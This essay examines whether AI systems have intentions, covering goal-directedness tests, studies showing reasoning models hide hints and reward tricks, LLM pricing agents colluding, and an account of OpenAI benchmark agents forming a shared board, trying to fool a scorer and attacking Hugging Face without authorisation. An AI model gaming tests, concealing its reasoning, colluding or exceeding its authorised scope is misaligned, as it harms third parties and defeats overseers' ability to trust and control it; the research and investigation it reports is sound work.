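According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention, and a well-known textbook called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition under which an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be at least as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome.

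Their example is Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. Suppose growth is worth 5 to her and watering costs her 1 in effort. Watering is then worth 4 and staying indoors is worth 0. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, staying indoors would be worth 5, so she would stay indoors. She therefore intends the growth. Watering also makes the path muddy, but if the path were certain to be muddy anyway, staying indoors would still be worth 0 and she would still water. The mud is a side effect. (Guaranteeing growth and mud together would also keep her indoors, so the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that has this effect.)

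The definition gives the right answer for a human depositor in a bank run. If her savings were safe whatever she did, she would stay at home, so she intends to keep them. If the bank were certain to close anyway, she would withdraw her money even sooner, so she does not intend the closure.

We cannot directly observe how much an AI system values an outcome, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test, which is to hold the outcome fixed and see whether the system acts differently. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. Collecting the coin was therefore not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one, although it was what the researchers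 had wanted. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change course.

In the test of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, an outcome was fixed by adding a sentence to the prompt. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 said to chew the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4's first reply was intended to get an ambulance there, because the reply changed once the ambulance was already coming.

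The same method fails in another of their examples. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the method implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger of the request more obvious. A sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome also gives the model new information, so a change in the reply does not show which of the two caused it.

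### The view that every aim comes from outside

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for intentions in AI systems. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and responsibility. In his view, AI systems have none of these. People set the systems' aims from outside, and the output varies because developers chose to build in randomness. He thinks calling such systems agents distracts from the companies that build and use them.

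Other writers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a speaker needs at least an implicit intention to settle which person or thing an ambiguous word refers to, and that language models cannot have such intentions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites researchers who restrict agency to systems that maintain themselves as living things do, which also excludes language models.

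Rehak's warning about responsibility seems right, since a company is still answerable for a product that has aims. His argument about where aims come from is weaker. A soldier gets most of his aims from his officers, but they become his when he acts on them. AI systems also don't always acquire the aim that people tried to give them, as the first CoinRun agent shows. Fourie describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, then an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, created fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. He treats the deception as anecdotal evidence of an instrumental goal, one that nobody programmed but that helps the system reach the goal it was given.

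Design decisions did cause the behaviour, as Rehak could reply. But a reason explains an act only under some descriptions, as Anscombe and Davidson held. Anthropic's reasons for training the model do not explain why it created fake identities.

Part of the dispute is about what an intention is. If an intention requires consciousness, no test of behaviour can settle whether a machine has one. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that AI systems have genuine intentionality. But explaining the transfer of the depositor's savings requires only something that works as an aim and something that works as a belief, and researchers can look for both.

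### Measuring aims and beliefs

A system may miss a goal because it is not pursuing it or because it is not able to reach it. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two. They first measured how well each model performed the parts of a task, and from this they estimated how well it could do if it used its abilities fully. Its score for goal-directedness is then

(actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

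Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. They often took too few measurements, even though they had measured well when that was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies.

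*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reaching a goal square in grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Someone who assumed that the model was trying only to reach the goal would have predicted most of its moves but not these detours.

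The researchers also found a rough map of the grid in the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. This counts against Rehak's claim that such systems have no internal representation of their situation. Freire and colleagues rightly caution that a model may not use all the information researchers can decode from it, but in this experiment the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map.

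The most detailed test for beliefs is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, a party game in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to guess. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. From one group of answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other group. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was worded as a bet.

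Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the number is a belief. Their experiment is also better evidence about beliefs than about aims, because the prompts often specified the model's aim, for example by stating how much worse it was to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. The results therefore fit a compromise in which the user supplies the aim and the model supplies the belief.

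Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse runs through a maze towards cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its run fits all three. This is a real difficulty, but people's intentions can be vague in the same way, as Anscombe pointed out. Further experiments, such as swapping the cheese for other food, can rule out some of these goals, even if they never leave exactly one.

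### Whether written reasoning shows what moved the model

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text shows what led to the answer, we can read the model's reasons instead of inferring them.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and three co-authors tested whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are what produced it. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue that favoured one answer. In some prompts, (A) was the right answer to every worked example, and in others the user suggested an answer. When the cue favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations defended the wrong answer on other grounds. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the cued answer, only one mentioned the cue. As in Davidson's problem, the stated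 reason fits the answer but is not what produced it.

Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen ran a similar experiment in 2025 on models trained to reason in writing. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a trick earned the reward. The models learned to use the trick on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

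Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, without planting hints, whether one thing was greater than another and, separately, whether the second was greater than the first. If a model answers yes both times and gives an argument each time, it is probably justifying an answer it was already inclined to give. GPT-4o mini gave such contradictory answers 13 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 0.04 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length.

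A model's written reasoning can still be informative, even though it may leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, the research organisation METR repeated the experiment with hints, but made some of them so complicated that a model could use them only by working through several steps. The written reasoning then almost always showed the model doing so. Smolin and Wilder's 2026 experiment is further evidence that the reasoning affects the answer. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

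What an agent's written reasoning includes is better evidence of its intentions than what it omits. If an agent writes that it will fake a test result and then fakes it, the plan is good evidence of why, especially if the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. The absence of such a plan is weak evidence that the agent had none, and training can weaken it further. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to go on cheating without mentioning it. It is safer to treat the reasoning as testimony, like the answers to Shiller's questionnaires, and check it by changing the supposed reason to see whether the behaviour changes.

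### A thousand copies

Suppose a thousand depositors at one bank each use an agent, all the agents run the same model, and one night every agent withdraws its customer's savings. Because the agents share the same weights, whatever made one likely to withdraw probably made the others likely to as well. The withdrawals therefore shouldn't be counted as a thousand independent judgments that the bank is unsound.

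The numbers of withdrawals can also be very different. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of withdrawing on a given night. If the agents' decisions are independent, about ten withdraw, and almost never more than 25. If they always decide alike, none withdraw on 99 nights out of a hundred, and on the remaining night all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but the bank may survive only the first. Between these extremes, *n* agents whose decisions have a correlation of *ρ* produce an average as variable as that of

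*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a thousand agents and a correlation of 0.1, this is about ten. Even with a correlation of 0.01, it is only about 91.

We may need one explanation instead of a thousand. A single trained disposition, such as a readiness to move money after a bad news report, could explain why so many agents acted on the same night, whereas the separate reasons of human depositors did not explain why so many of them acted at once. But a shared disposition does not show that the agents had a joint intention. Two copies that do the same thing because they have the same weights are no more acting together than two clocks that show the same time. A shared disposition also does not show that the developer intended it, since training can produce dispositions that nobody intended. The researchers did not intend their first CoinRun agent to ignore the coin.

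Differences in the agents' tasks weaken the argument, because the same disposition can lead to different behaviour in different situations. If one copy of a model plays the werewolf and another plays a villager, each will try to get the other out of the game. Differences in information also weaken it, since an agent that never retrieved the news report has no reason to react to it. Even copies with the same task and information can diverge, because randomness in the choice of words can lead them to reason differently. Smolin and Wilder found that answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers given after another piece about the same case, but generally less well than answers given after the same piece did.

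The news report is a rival explanation, since a thousand people who read it might also have withdrawn their savings, even though people share no weights. We could test the two explanations by giving the same report and instructions to agents that run a different company's model. If those agents also move the money, the report explains more of what happened than any peculiarity of the first model does. Otherwise, the first model's disposition is the better explanation.

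## Collective outcomes among interacting AI systems

A thousand AI agents that share a disposition and retrieve the same news report could empty a bank on the same night without affecting one another. But many AI systems do affect one another. A pricing program may lower its price when a rival's program does, which can lead the rival's program to lower its price again. Explaining what one such system does therefore leaves open what several produce together, as it does with depositors in a bank run. Researchers have studied this in sellers' prices, conventions and shared resources.

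### How programs learn to punish a price cut

Suppose two shops sell the same coffee machine, and each lets a program set a high or low price every morning. If both prices are high, each shop earns 3 that day, and if both are low, each earns 1. If only one is low, that shop earns 4 and the other earns nothing. On any single day the shops face the herders' dilemma, since the low price earns more whatever the other shop charges. Unlike the herders, who met only once, the shops compete every day, so a price cut today can affect what the rival charges tomorrow.

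Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs compete repeatedly in simulated markets of this general kind. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of numbers, one for each action in each situation. Each number, Q, estimates the profit that will follow from that action, now and later. For the two shops, the situation is what both charged yesterday. After each choice the program corrects one entry in the table:

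new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (today's profit + δ × highest Q in the new situation).

Here α sets how far one day's experience moves the estimate, and δ sets how much tomorrow's profit counts compared with today's. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes picks one at random to learn what the alternatives are worth.

Suppose the rival's program charges the high price after any day on which the two prices matched, and the low price after any day on which they differed. If δ is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. A cut earns 4 today, but the next day both prices are low, and only then do they go back up. So the cut is worth

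4 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 30) = 29.2.

If the program's table starts with an estimate of 35 for cutting, each trial reduces that estimate. With α at 0.1 and the other entries correct, the first trial lowers it to 34.42. Once the estimate falls below 30, the program stops cutting its price except when it experiments. It also learns to charge the low price on the day after a cut, because the rival's price will be low that day and a high price would earn nothing. Each program therefore learns to punish cuts by learning which prices are profitable against a rival that punishes them.

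In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the programs typically reached prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the old prices. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and they could not communicate. Prices were lower with three or four sellers but stayed well above the competitive level. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning.

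High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which programs without memory of past actions restricted their output even more than programs with memory. The programs without memory could not have been punishing a rival's past actions, so they had probably failed to learn what was best for them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two copies of a standard learning rule called UCB kept prices close to the maximum, although UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't use the rival's price. Among the other standard programs, 20 of the 21 pairings were near the competitive price after ten million rounds.

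The shopkeepers' intentions explain why the programs were installed, but not why prices are high, because each shopkeeper would have had the same reason to install a program that ended up charging low prices. If we grant that the programs have aims, those aims explain more. Ward and colleagues test whether an agent intends an outcome by considering what it would do if that outcome were guaranteed. If the rival's price were certain to stay high, a program that had learned this would cut its own price and earn 4 a day instead of 3. By this test, each program keeps its price high in order to keep the rival's price high. The high prices are then intended, although neither shopkeeper chose them and the programs have no joint intention. The programs resemble Tieffenbach's drivers, each of whom individually aims at an outcome that depends on the others.

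### Petrol stations in Germany

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for petrol and what it pays. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that suggested a station had started using it. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

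A station that adopts software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, for example by having a better manager. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station. They found that margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In a 2020 version of the paper, they estimated that margins rose by 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted, and did not change where only one did.

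If the software had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, a station without competitors should have gained from it too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, but the data on margins cannot establish how. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have been designed to follow a rival's price upwards. Competing stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the idea that pricing software can act as a hub that helps the firms using it to collude. Someone at the hub might then have intended the result, in which case we would need a hidden-hand explanation instead.

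### Sellers that use language models

Few shops could wait hundreds of thousands of rounds for a program to learn to set prices, but a language model is already trained and can start at once. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing sellers an agent based on GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, the agent received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention colluding or retaliating. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

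The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In the first set they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and in the second they told it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level of 1.47 with both sets. They averaged about 1.69 with the second set and were higher with the first, sometimes exceeding 1.92, the price that would have maximized a monopolist's profit. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, and prices averaged 1.79.

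The agents' notes suggested that the reason was a concern about price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because written reasoning can be misleading, Fish and colleagues tested whether this concern affected prices. They went back to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its other notes, and let it choose again. Over about 3,000 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopolist's markup of 0.92. When the researchers used sentences about undercutting the competitor instead, prices fell by 0.038. They deleted the other notes in both cases, so the content of the plans must have mattered.

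This is unusually direct evidence that a stated reason helped to produce a price, though the effect was small. The agents' retaliation was also mild. With the first set of instructions, when a competitor cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next round. That may not have been enough to make undercutting unprofitable, so the agents may have feared price wars more than they needed to.

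In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) object that these experiments mostly pair identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real competitors differ. They varied the agents in a similar market, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed the patient agents, but not the short-sighted ones, to maximise profit over a long period.

| Competing sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
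|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some of these differences matter a lot, but not all differences protect customers. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. Groups of three sellers charged higher prices than pairs did, although they took longer to reach them.

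Keppo and colleagues changed the period over which agents were supposed to maximise profit. This is a much stronger intervention than the one Fish and colleagues used, which may explain why their results on patience seem to conflict. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits, and the agents' prices barely changed. But the instruction still mentioned profits "over many periods", and the agents expressed *more* concern about price wars in their notes.

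Bichler and colleagues found that technical choices can matter as much as the agents' instructions. Agents that read the full price history and named one price per round kept prices high, even in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Other agents read only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, produced a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. A seller might choose the second setup because it needs fewer calls to the model and so costs less. If her competitor did the same, they would compete harder, though neither wanted to.

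### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts look for what they have called "a meeting of minds", which is close to what philosophers call a joint intention. Firms do not break this law if they keep their prices high only because each expects the others to. Calvano and colleagues point out that programs that learn to do the same would escape a policy aimed at explicit agreements.

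Fish and colleagues describe how language models could set collusive prices that no merchant intended. A merchant who doesn't want to fix prices asks the model whether it would collude, and it answers that it would not, as GPT-4 did when the researchers asked. Several merchants could in good faith then let the model set their prices and still charge customers close to a monopoly price, without agreeing to anything and without their agents exchanging messages.

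American courts and legislatures have focused on cases where competitors share software or data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. In November 2025 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data to calculate current rents and from training its models on private data less than a year old. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the RealPage case, since an agent that cannot see a rival's price cuts cannot reliably punish them.

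New York and California passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. New York prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates between landlords by analysing their data. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends. Plaintiffs can also bring these cases more easily, because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

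California defines a shared pricing algorithm broadly enough that it might include a language model used by two competitors who give it each other's prices. But the ban on using such an algorithm applies only when there is an agreement, so it probably would not cover the merchants who acted in good faith. New York's law depends less on proving an agreement, but it applies only to housing.

The law could regulate prices and conduct instead of looking for a shared intention. Keppo and colleagues favour measuring outcomes, because high prices harm consumers whatever the reasoning behind them. This would avoid having to decide what a language model intended. However, prices can be high for innocent reasons, such as rising costs, and a court would need another way to decide which seller had done wrong. Regulators could also hold firms responsible for checking what their agents do. Fish and colleagues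 quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, as saying "'The model did it' is not compliance" in May 2026.

### Conventions that nobody proposed

Agents can also settle on a common practice. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran an experiment called the naming game, usually with 24 agents that all used the same language model. At each step, the researchers picked two agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five meetings, but the researchers did not tell it in the prompt that it belonged to a group.

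Each agent aimed to choose the same letter as its current partner. At first the agents rarely matched, but then one letter began to spread, and soon nearly all of them were choosing it. This happened with all four models the researchers tested, and with as many as 200 agents or 26 letters. The agents' aim explains why they repeated letters that had worked, and their random meetings explain how local successes spread through the group. Like the drivers who all keep to the right, the agents needed no plan for the whole population.

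Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference for them. In one test with only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 and starting with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. By the third meeting, the figure had risen to 56.3 per cent. Ashery and colleagues traced the difference to how the model responded to failure. An agent that had failed twice, playing first M and then Q, chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed in the opposite order chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. These figures would have been equal if the model had treated the two letters alike.

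Each agent had a biased way of responding to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory could not reveal. The meetings supplied those histories and amplified the bias. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that only the group was biased. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its components and cannot be explained from their individual behaviour. By that definition, the bias is emergent only if we leave out how each agent behaves after meeting others. The result is a good reason to test models with many different histories as well as in isolation.

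Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. In one population of 48 agents running Llama 3, a single committed agent, or 2 per cent of the population, was enough to replace the weaker convention. With Llama 2, it sometimes took 67 per cent. With Llama 3.1, the group could abandon the weaker convention without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

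If someone added the committed agents to cause such a reversal, their intention explains part of it. But their success would also depend on how the other agents were disposed to respond, as it did for the agitator who paid someone to break a second window, so the same plan could succeed with one model and fail with another.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, question how much these populations resemble a society. They object that the study had only two competing conventions among otherwise identical agents. The tests of bias and committed minorities did use only two conventions, but the agents also converged when they had ten or more letters to choose from. The objection about identical agents is more serious, because agents that run the same model all share its biased response to failure, and mixing models might weaken or reverse that bias. Ashery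 and colleagues recommend testing mixed groups, and groups in which agents meet some partners more often than others.

### A lake with too few fish

In the naming game, every agent gains from coordinating. Sharing a resource is harder, because each agent can gain by taking more than its share. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues studied this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one scenario, five agents based on language models fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to one another. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit.

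If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again a month later. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

Most of the models failed to keep the resource going, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did much better when they could communicate. Piatti and colleagues concluded that the agents often failed because they did not work out how their catches would affect the lake in the long run. The agents also did much better when reminded what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount.

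This suggests that many of these agents were more like the hog farmers than the herders. If so, better reasoning should help them, but they could still face the herders' problem.

There is some evidence that AI systems trained to reason at length can still fail to cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested language models in a game where each player could contribute money to a common fund, or keep it and still benefit from what others contributed. Players could also pay to reward or punish one another. Some ordinary language models cooperated consistently, whereas models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less. This counts against assuming that more capable models will preserve shared resources because they can foresee the consequences of exhausting them. It does not show that such models always exhaust shared resources,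 since contributing to a fund differs from drawing on a limited resource, and companies have released many newer models since then.

The explanation also differs between the two experiments. In the lake experiment, an agent takes 12 tons because it aims to catch fish and fails to think ahead, and the rate at which fish reproduce explains why this ruins everyone. In the second game, however, an agent that keeps its money may foresee the result exactly. No agent in either experiment needs to want the resource to run out.

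### From simulations to deployed systems

Lee and colleagues argue that no real society of AI agents exists yet. They say it would need many agents interacting over a long period, with their own objectives, common rules and the ability to make their own decisions. Two or three agents negotiating prices are too few. Programs that trade shares according to fixed strategies are numerous enough, but they attribute any patterns among these programs to the firms that designed the strategies.

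The firms whose trading programs were involved in the crash of May 2010 chose the programs' rules, but none of them intended the crash. Tracing a pattern back to people's design decisions tells us who could have acted differently, not whether anybody intended the pattern. The number of agents also seems to matter less for whether they cause harm than for whether we call them a society. For example, Assad and colleagues found higher margins in markets with only two petrol stations.

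Even so, most of the experiments leave out things that could change the result. High prices may attract a new competitor, but Fish and colleagues' market always has the same two sellers. Choosing a letter has no consequences outside the naming game, whereas real conventions can favour some people over others. Darius and colleagues describe only hypothetical scenarios in which trading agents in an electricity grid copy one another or keep prices high. Simulations can also understate a problem. Fish and colleagues did not let their agents exchange messages, and they cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents that could communicate did so to collude.

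Companies have begun to use such systems. Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta Air Lines uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but they consider these uses too recent to have produced much public data. The German study suggests what to look for once the data exist. If language models help sellers only by predicting demand better, a seller without competitors should gain as much as any other, but if they weaken competition, margins should rise mainly where all competing sellers use them. Researchers could then compare markets where sellers use the same model with markets where they use different ones, to see how much of the increase depends on sharing a model.

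## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Researchers set up the naming game and the fishing lake to see what AI agents would do together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began working together at the company, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of their messages and written reasoning survive, so we can check who intended what in more detail than we can for most crowds or markets.

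Two members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

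### A check that did not exist

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers had not intended.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for ideas. Other agents began posting there too, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Over 50 agents were posting on this improvised board within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually did.

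The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which would have earned them a perfect score if they had submitted it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would notice.

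This search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July one agent found a way in, and others quickly joined. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. That night a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

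### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to sort the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
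| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. That was not exactly wrong, but many of these agents already thought their tasks had no answer. The two motives are also hard to separate, since the record of an earlier attempt might show both a solution and how it was scored.

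The agents' reasons depended on a false belief, like those of a depositor who withdraws her money because she wrongly believes her bank is insolvent. In this respect they are more like the hog farmers than the herders. One accurate sentence about the scoring would have removed most agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face, but they would also have learned from it that they could cheat without anyone noticing.

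The agents did know that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their break-in to Hugging Face's systems was therefore intentional under the description "unauthorised attack". The break-in was a means to an end, and any harm to Hugging Face seems to have been a side effect that did not serve that end. By the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, an agent guaranteed a description of the scorer would mostly have had no reason to continue the attack.

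### Coordinators, volunteers and refusals

On the morning of 9 July a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which took the name PHASEONE. PHASEONE decided to delegate instead of trying to "own everything", and it sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those sent on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on its assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received one that traced back to it. But the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face were other agents.

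Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they were poisoned, and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent with a large budget worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to a test that might crash it permanently, and its transcript ends right after the attempt.

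*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares the agents with people who help strangers after a disaster, often giving something up to do so. The comparison is somewhat weak, because an agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by volunteering, but it also gains nothing. Every agent could use a discovery once it was posted on the board, so each had a reason to leave the risky work to others, much as each herder on a shared pasture has a reason to add a cow. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, unlike in the experiments where models trained to reason at length kept their money out of a common fund.

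A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. Another carried on but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. One agent asked the board whether it could use an account that was not its own to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. At most six agents considered warning a human, and none did.

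### How far to trust the record

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits, they had transcripts covering only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third, they received transcripts that they believe cover over 90 per cent of what happened on the board. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so many of the published "thoughts" are paraphrases. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

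No one could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of data, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues worry that its summaries exaggerate how well the agents reasoned and coordinated. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them deliberately.

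The counts of agents and messages on the board are fairly safe from these problems because they rest mainly on simple text searches. The figure of about 700 attackers is less reliable because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. The motives are less certain still, because an AI system sorted them too, nobody had time to check its work closely, and written reasoning may omit what actually moved an agent. But the agents' conduct fits the motives they wrote down. They kept looking for ways to fool the scorer after they had the flags, which would make little sense if they had only wanted answers.

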